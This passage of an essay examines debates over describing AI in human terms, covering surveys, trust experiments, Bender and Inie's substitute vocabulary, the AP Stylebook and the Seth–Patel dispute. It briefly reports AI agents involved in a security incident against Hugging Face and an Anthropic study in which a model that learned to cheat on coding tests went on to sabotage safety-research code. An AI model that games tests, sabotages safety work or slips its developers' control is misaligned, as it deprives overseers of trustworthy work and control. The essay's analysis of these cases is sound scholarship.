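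Some critics suspect that the ambiguity is convenient. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) call it "glosslighting" when someone gives a familiar word a narrow technical meaning but still benefits from its ordinary one. A company could advertise a model that "reasons" and, when someone objects, reply that it only meant the model writes intermediate text. The critics' objection is fair if the company relies on the ordinary meaning to sell the product, but many technical terms were borrowed from everyday language without misleading anyone for long.

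### What the public believes

In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a nationally representative sample of Americans over twelve months. They sorted these into 20 common types and used language models to rate how human, warm and competent each one made AI seem. Over the year, ratings for human-likeness rose by 34 per cent and for warmth by 41 per cent. The metaphors and ratings together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. But people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors, so the survey cannot show whether the metaphors or the trust came first.

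Surveys about whether AI has experiences produce very different figures depending on the question. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a 100-point scale. They reported in 2024 that 67 per cent chose a rating above the lowest point, a figure that includes people who thought such a capacity barely possible. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, about one in five American adults said that some existing AI was sentient.

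Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public for the probability that AI with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. These are the median answers.

| Group | By 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% |
| US public | 5% | 30% | 60% |

The two groups differ less than the dispute over wording suggests. Philosophers were also sceptical in a 2020 survey, two years before ChatGPT. Freire and colleagues report that 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that current systems were conscious, while 82 per cent rejected or leaned against it. They also note that more frequent users of language models attribute more consciousness to them. The reverse seems to have happened with desktop computers. However, people who see a mind in a chatbot may also choose to use it more.

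### Whether human-like wording changes trust

Critics often say that describing AI in human terms makes people trust it too much. The 2025 version of Ibrahim and Cheng's paper cites many studies that connect seeing AI as human-like with greater trust, reliance and willingness to disclose private information. This connection does not show that a writer's choice of words causes the trust, which researchers can test only by changing the words and nothing else.

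In 2024 the computing researcher Nanna Inie, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues tested whether describing AI in human terms makes people trust it more. They gave 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some of which used human terms and some of which did not. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms, and the kind of product mattered more than the wording. The result is awkward for critics of such language, including Inie and Bender, who are two of the most prominent. But the participants only read about the products, so the experiment could not show whether wording changes how far people rely on a system they use every day.

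Changing how the system speaks has a slightly clearer effect. In an experiment by Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024), 2,165 Americans received answers from a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system". People judged the "I" answers more accurate and less risky, but only on one of the topics. Adding a voice to the text raised accuracy ratings more generally.

Comparing a chatbot to a person can also lower expectations. Pranav Khadpe and colleagues told 260 people that a chatbot was like, for example, a toddler or a trained professional. After using it, people rated it more highly if the description had suggested low competence, presumably because it did better than they had expected. In 2025 Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reported experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. Making a chatbot behave more like a person made it seem more human but did not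 reliably increase trust. Some features that increased trust in Brazil reduced it in Japan. These experiments count against any simple rule that human-like language makes people trust AI.

### Bender and Inie's substitutes

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue instead that human terms hide the limits of these systems and their basic differences from human thinking. In June 2026 they followed it with *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, a list of replacements for those terms. They recommend describing what a system is for, treating people as the ones who act, and avoiding metaphors about thinking.

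| Usual term | Bender and Inie's substitute |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Probabilistic automation |
| Speech recognition | Automatic transcription |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT |
| Chatbot | Conversation simulator |
| Goal | Success condition |
| Hallucination | Undesirable output |
| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

"Automatic transcription" is at least as clear as the usual term, and "the students used ChatGPT" makes clear who did what. Other substitutes lose information. "Undesirable output" covers an insult, a badly formatted table and an invented reference, but people use "hallucination" only for the last. Bender and Inie reply that the system produces all its text in the same way, so on its side there is no fundamental difference between desirable and undesirable output.

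Researchers can test claims about the mechanism behind hallucinations by examining a model's internal computations. When Lindsey and colleagues traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found features that made the model decline to answer by default, and other features, active for familiar names, that suppressed this refusal. When they switched on the "familiar" features for a made-up person, the model made false claims about him. At least some hallucinations therefore have a particular internal cause, which would be harder to discuss using a term as broad as "undesirable output". "Hallucination" is also a poor name, because the model is not perceiving anything.

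The last substitute in the table isn't neutral either. Bender and Inie like it partly because its initials make a "suitably gross acronym". Glessmer (2026) objects even to "tool" and has decided to write "AI products" instead, as a reminder that companies sell them for profit. McDermott's G0034 is neutral, but it is much harder to find a neutral word that readers will understand.

### Seth and Patel on an AI "civilization"

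On 29 August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published what he called a plain English account of a security incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called groups of agents "civilizations" and wrote that they "became giddy with excitement" and "desperately wanted" things, and that many "died trying".

The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Dwarkesh Patel's account "dangerously misleading". He argued that its wording distracts attention from OpenAI's poor safeguards, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights on the grounds that agents might die or suffer. Marcus (2026) reprints most of Seth's criticism and agrees with it in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

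Seth's case is strongest against words for feelings. A model trained on human writing would produce excited messages whether or not it felt excitement, so the agents' messages cannot establish that anything was giddy. But Seth also objected to "discovered", "assumed" and "figure out", which we can use for a chess program that finds a winning move without implying that it feels anything. His own comparison would also mislead readers about the mechanism. He wrote that agents do what their code tells them, "just as water finds its way down a slope", but training, not code that anyone wrote, determined how these agents would behave, and the result surprised the people who ran them.

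Patel replied that he would call an alien species a civilization if it behaved this way, and that he saw no value in avoiding words like "intention" if the behaviour makes no sense without them. He also pointed out that the agents called themselves a "collective". Wright (2026) reports the exchange in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* and answers that human-like language is no evidence of conscious experience. Wright nevertheless admits using "groupthink" and "altruism" in earlier coverage, because such words make a technical story easier to follow.

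The economist Christian Catalini developed Seth's first reason. He wrote that "the model did not want to escape" and that the real problem was a race that rewards AI companies for neglecting security. In May, Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) had made a similar point about policy documents. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), of the privacy group EPIC, argue in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that anthropomorphic language lets large companies control the debate over regulation. However, we can describe what a system wanted and still hold its developer responsible, just as we can say that a dog wanted to chase a cyclist and still fine its owner for leaving the gate open.

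Hurley (2026) found in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* that people's employers did not predict which side they took on describing AI in human terms. Two philosophers at Google DeepMind, for example, disagreed. Atoosa Kasirzadeh asked safety researchers to stop using words like "self-sacrificing" and "suicide" for what agents do. Henry Shevlin warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism", because people who think of these systems as tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable than they are. In November, Davis (2026) argued in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that human terms exaggerate the threat. Davis and Shevlin agree that human terms make AI seem more dangerous, but differ over whether that brings readers closer to the truth.

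### The AP Stylebook and the *New York Times*

Many American journalists follow the Associated Press Stylebook, which has advised since 2023 against giving AI human characteristics or gendered pronouns, as Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. In August 2026 someone on Bluesky asked the AP to ban "hallucinate" too, calling the word "industry-friendly", according to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026). On 23 September the Stylebook repeated its general rule in a post that began, "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand."

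*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected the objections. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Shevlin noted that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and that people often use such words without meaning them literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that AIs clearly think, and that any definition of thinking must be wrong if it excludes a system able to solve a Millennium Prize problem.

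Rozenshtein's objection is the most convincing. The reminder combined a rule about wording with a claim about what AI is, and the rule can be justified without the claim. An editor can reasonably ask reporters not to write "the chatbot felt" on the grounds that nobody has shown that it did. Shevlin's example is weaker, because readers of a film review know that the robot is fictional, while readers of a news story may not know how literally to take "the chatbot understood". Ball's argument depends on defining thinking by what it achieves, and by that definition current AI does think, but so did the chess computer Deep Blue.

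The AP's advice on what journalists should do got less attention. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) quotes the AP telling them to explain what a system does and how well, who built it and whom it could affect. Someone who thinks that AI understands could follow all of this advice. The AP also accepts some of the vocabulary that Bender and Inie reject. Roush (2026) reports in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* that the stylebook's May 2026 edition added an entry for "AI agent" and advised reporters to explain what the technology does when they use the term.

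On 1 October the *New York Times* published an essay by the literary scholar Leif Weatherby, *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They’re Human* (2026). Weatherby objects to human descriptions of AI that he thinks begin in AI research and spread to headlines and policy, where they feed panic about AI getting out of control. His example is a comparison by Anthropic researchers between their models and Edmund in *King Lear*, who is called base and decides to become so. The researchers suggested that a model that learns to cheat at one task may come to behave like a wrongdoer in general. Weatherby does not object to all human language about non-humans. He says that his dog loves him, and might address a chatbot as "you".

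### Experiments on blame and prediction

Researchers have tested the argument about responsibility less than the one about trust. Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2020) gave people a story about an artist who made a portrait with AI, based on a real portrait that sold at auction for $432,000. Some versions described the AI as a tool and others as an agent. Readers of the agent versions gave less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who had developed the AI. The wording moved credit towards the developer, whereas Catalini and Brookings fear that human terms move blame away from developers. Because a painting is very different from a security failure, someone should repeat the experiment with a news report about harm. Both versions could give the same facts about the company's decisions, but one would say what the agents "wanted" and the other what their training had rewarded.

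By contrast, Goedecke (2026) claims in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that treating AI as human-like predicts its behaviour better. He points out that we say Amazon "wants" something without thinking that a company has feelings, which is an example of Dennett's intentional stance. He accepts that the OpenAI agents can also be described as algorithms shaped by their training, but says that this account needs a new explanation for each kind of cooperation, while the human one covers them all. But he was explaining behaviour that had already happened, and human motives are so varied that they could also have explained agents that refused to cooperate, as some did. In a fair test, people on each side would write down their predictions before the next experiment.

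The research behind Weatherby's example comes closer to such a test. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging code meant for safety research. The researchers then repeated the training with an added line telling the model that the shortcuts were acceptable. The model still cheated, but its bad behaviour in the unrelated tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

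The training rewarded the same shortcuts in both cases, so the difference came from how the instructions described them. Someone who thought about what cheating means to people might well have tried that line, but someone who thought of it only as meeting a "success condition" would have had little reason to. Weatherby could still accept the result and reject the comparison with Edmund. Models learn from text in which people who cheat often do other bad things too, and a model could learn that association without having any view of its own character.
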